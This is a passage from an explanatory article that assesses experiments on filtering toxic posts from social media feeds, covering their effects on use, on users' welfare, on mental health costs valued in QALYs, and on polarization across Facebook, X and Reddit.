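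The corrected rate is still rough. It assumes that advertising revenue depends on views, which fell by 14%. If revenue depends instead on time spent, which fell by 35% on Kalra's estimate, the rate drops to about 100 per rupee, though the records of time are less reliable than those of views. The rate is also an average over very different users. With the random feed, the fifth of users whose baseline feeds were least toxic viewed as many posts as before and saw more toxic ones.

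### Is less use a loss to users?

Economists often infer what people like from what they do. By that reasoning, people who use a feed less must be getting less from it. Kalra applies this to TipTop, arguing that users value personalised ranking because it saves them searching. That is plausible for the random feed, which made it harder to find the greetings and devotional posts that many users came for.

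The inference from time spent to welfare is weaker when a filter removes something that provokes people. Suppose that an evening's feed without insults is worth 20 points to Dana, and that seeing an insult lowers that value by 3. After seeing one, she gains 1 point more from reading the replies than from scrolling on, so she spends five minutes reading them. The insult has lengthened her visit but left her with 18 points instead of 20. Her time on the platform is therefore a poor measure of her welfare, even though each choice she made was sensible.

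Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this idea in a survey experiment that accompanied the 2022 browser trial. They recruited 4,120 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and showed some of them more toxic posts than others. Participants could click to see the comments on a post, which took time and earned them nothing extra. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click, a rise of 18% relative to the average. Answers to a recall question at the end ruled out the possibility that people had simply paid more attention to the toxic posts. The team concludes that toxicity arouses curiosity. This fits the browser trial, where people opened fewer comment sections once the extension hid toxic posts.

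To measure welfare, the researchers asked how much money participants would want for a future task that involved reading similar posts. A higher price suggests that people expect to dislike the posts. Some participants had seen a hateful post without profanity and others a profane post without hate:

| Compared with a similar, less toxic post | Payment wanted | How entertaining people found it |
|---|---|---|
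| Hateful post | Higher, but the evidence is only suggestive | Less |
| Profane post | No significant difference | More |

Clicking and welfare can therefore diverge, but the evidence that they move in opposite directions comes from the hateful post and is weak. The experiment also showed people particular posts in a survey, not in their own feeds. Its clearest lesson for feed trials is that "toxic" content includes things people enjoy as well as things they dislike, and a filter with a single toxicity cut-off removes both.

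Asking people for a price is also limited because they can only price the effects they foresee. Participants in the mental health trial did not notice that their feeds had changed, so they could hardly have predicted a rise in loneliness. The trial's registered plan included asking people how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts temporarily, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues dropped this part.

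### How more symptoms become $158

The team instead put a price on the symptoms themselves, using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1 QALY and a year in worse health counts as less. A published formula converts a person's depression score, anxiety score and age into a health value on this scale. The researchers added the average rise in symptoms to each participant's own baseline scores and used the formula to compare that person's health value with and without the rise. On average it fell by 0.0195. Over six weeks, the loss is

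0.0195 × 6/52 ≈ 0.00225 QALYs,

or about 0.8 days in full health. Valuing a QALY at each participant's annual household income gives an average cost of $158, with a 95% interval from $38 to $243. The average corresponds to about $70,000 per QALY. At the standard prices of $50,000, $100,000 and $150,000, the cost would be $113, $225 and $338.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues call the income-based figure conservative, but it gives the same symptoms 3.5 times as much weight in a household earning $175,000 as in one earning $50,000.

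The interval allows for sampling error and different versions of the formula, but not for how symptoms changed over time. The calculation assumes that the increase in symptoms was at its full size throughout the six weeks. If it grew steadily from zero, the cost would be about half as large. But symptoms were still higher at twelve weeks, and counting the second six weeks would nearly double the cost. If the true effect on symptoms were 0.05 SD instead of 0.15 SD, the cost would be about $50.

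The figure's largest omission is the effect on people other than the reader, including those whom toxic posts attack and the victims of any offline violence the posts encourage. The team warns against subtracting the figure from the benefits of reducing these harms. A browser extension could not have produced most of those benefits anyway, because it hides a post from one reader and leaves it visible to everyone else, though a platform-wide filter might. Suppose a campaign of abuse lowers its target's health value by 0.2 for six weeks. That is about ten times the average reader's loss, so a filter would break even on health if it spared one such target for every ten users.

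To reduce the drawbacks for readers, the researchers also suggest measures such as covering toxic posts with a warning that readers can click through, or letting them choose their own toxicity cut-off. Their trial did not test either measure.

### Must a better feed cost a platform use?

A platform is on the Pareto frontier if it can't improve one outcome without making another worse. If its ranking already maximized use, any other order would reduce use. Stray and colleagues argue that the rise in time on X shows that not every platform is in this position. The table gives each program's effect on polarization (in SDs) and on time (in minutes per day). The last column gives the sum of the three time effects.

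| Program | Polarization | Facebook | X | Reddit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive qualities up, toxicity and persuasion down | −0.042 | −0.366 | +0.477 | −0.221 | −0.110 |
| Positive qualities up | −0.015 | −0.302 | +0.151 | −0.191 | −0.342 |
| Posts that challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.458 | +0.355 | −0.144 | −0.247 |
| Posts both parties would value | −0.011 | +0.064 | −0.505 | +0.011 | −0.430 |
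| News added | −0.044 | −0.380 | +0.187 | −0.036 | −0.229 |

All five sums are negative, although most are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The published effects on total time look better, including a rise of 0.064 minutes, but the published total is not a simple sum of the three platforms. In the first row's analysis, it averages 8.55 minutes a day, while the platform averages add to 10.35.

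The sum fell by about 1% with the program that demoted toxic posts, which supports the claim that the overall loss is small. But each company decides for itself whether to demote such posts. Facebook would lose 6.6% of desktop time if it did, and it gains nothing when its users spend longer on X.

The case for a double gain therefore rests on X. Likes, shares and other reactions also rose there, by 0.48 a day with the same program, so the extra time was not just idle scrolling. But each person had the same program on all three platforms, so the trial can't show that changing X's feed reduced polarization. The baseline gap in time on X between treated and control users could also account for much of the rise.

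A robustness check adds to the doubt. Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X for more than five minutes a week at baseline. Among the remaining participants, who made up most of the sample, polarization still fell by 0.027 SD, but total time also fell, by 0.43 minutes a day, and time on X no longer rose. This suggests that the two gains may have come largely from different people, though it doesn't refute the argument, because time on X could hardly have risen much among people who rarely visit it.

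Even a platform on the frontier could probably make a small improvement while losing very little use. If a ranking already maximises use, the loss from a slight change grows roughly with the square of its size, while the benefit grows in proportion to it. Suppose that demoting toxic posts at full strength reduces use by 4%. Demoting them at a quarter of that strength would reduce use by 4% / 16 = 0.25% and still bring about a quarter of the benefit. The Challenge used only one weight for toxicity, so it can't show whether real feeds behave this way. A trial on one platform that gave different groups different weights could measure the trade-off directly.
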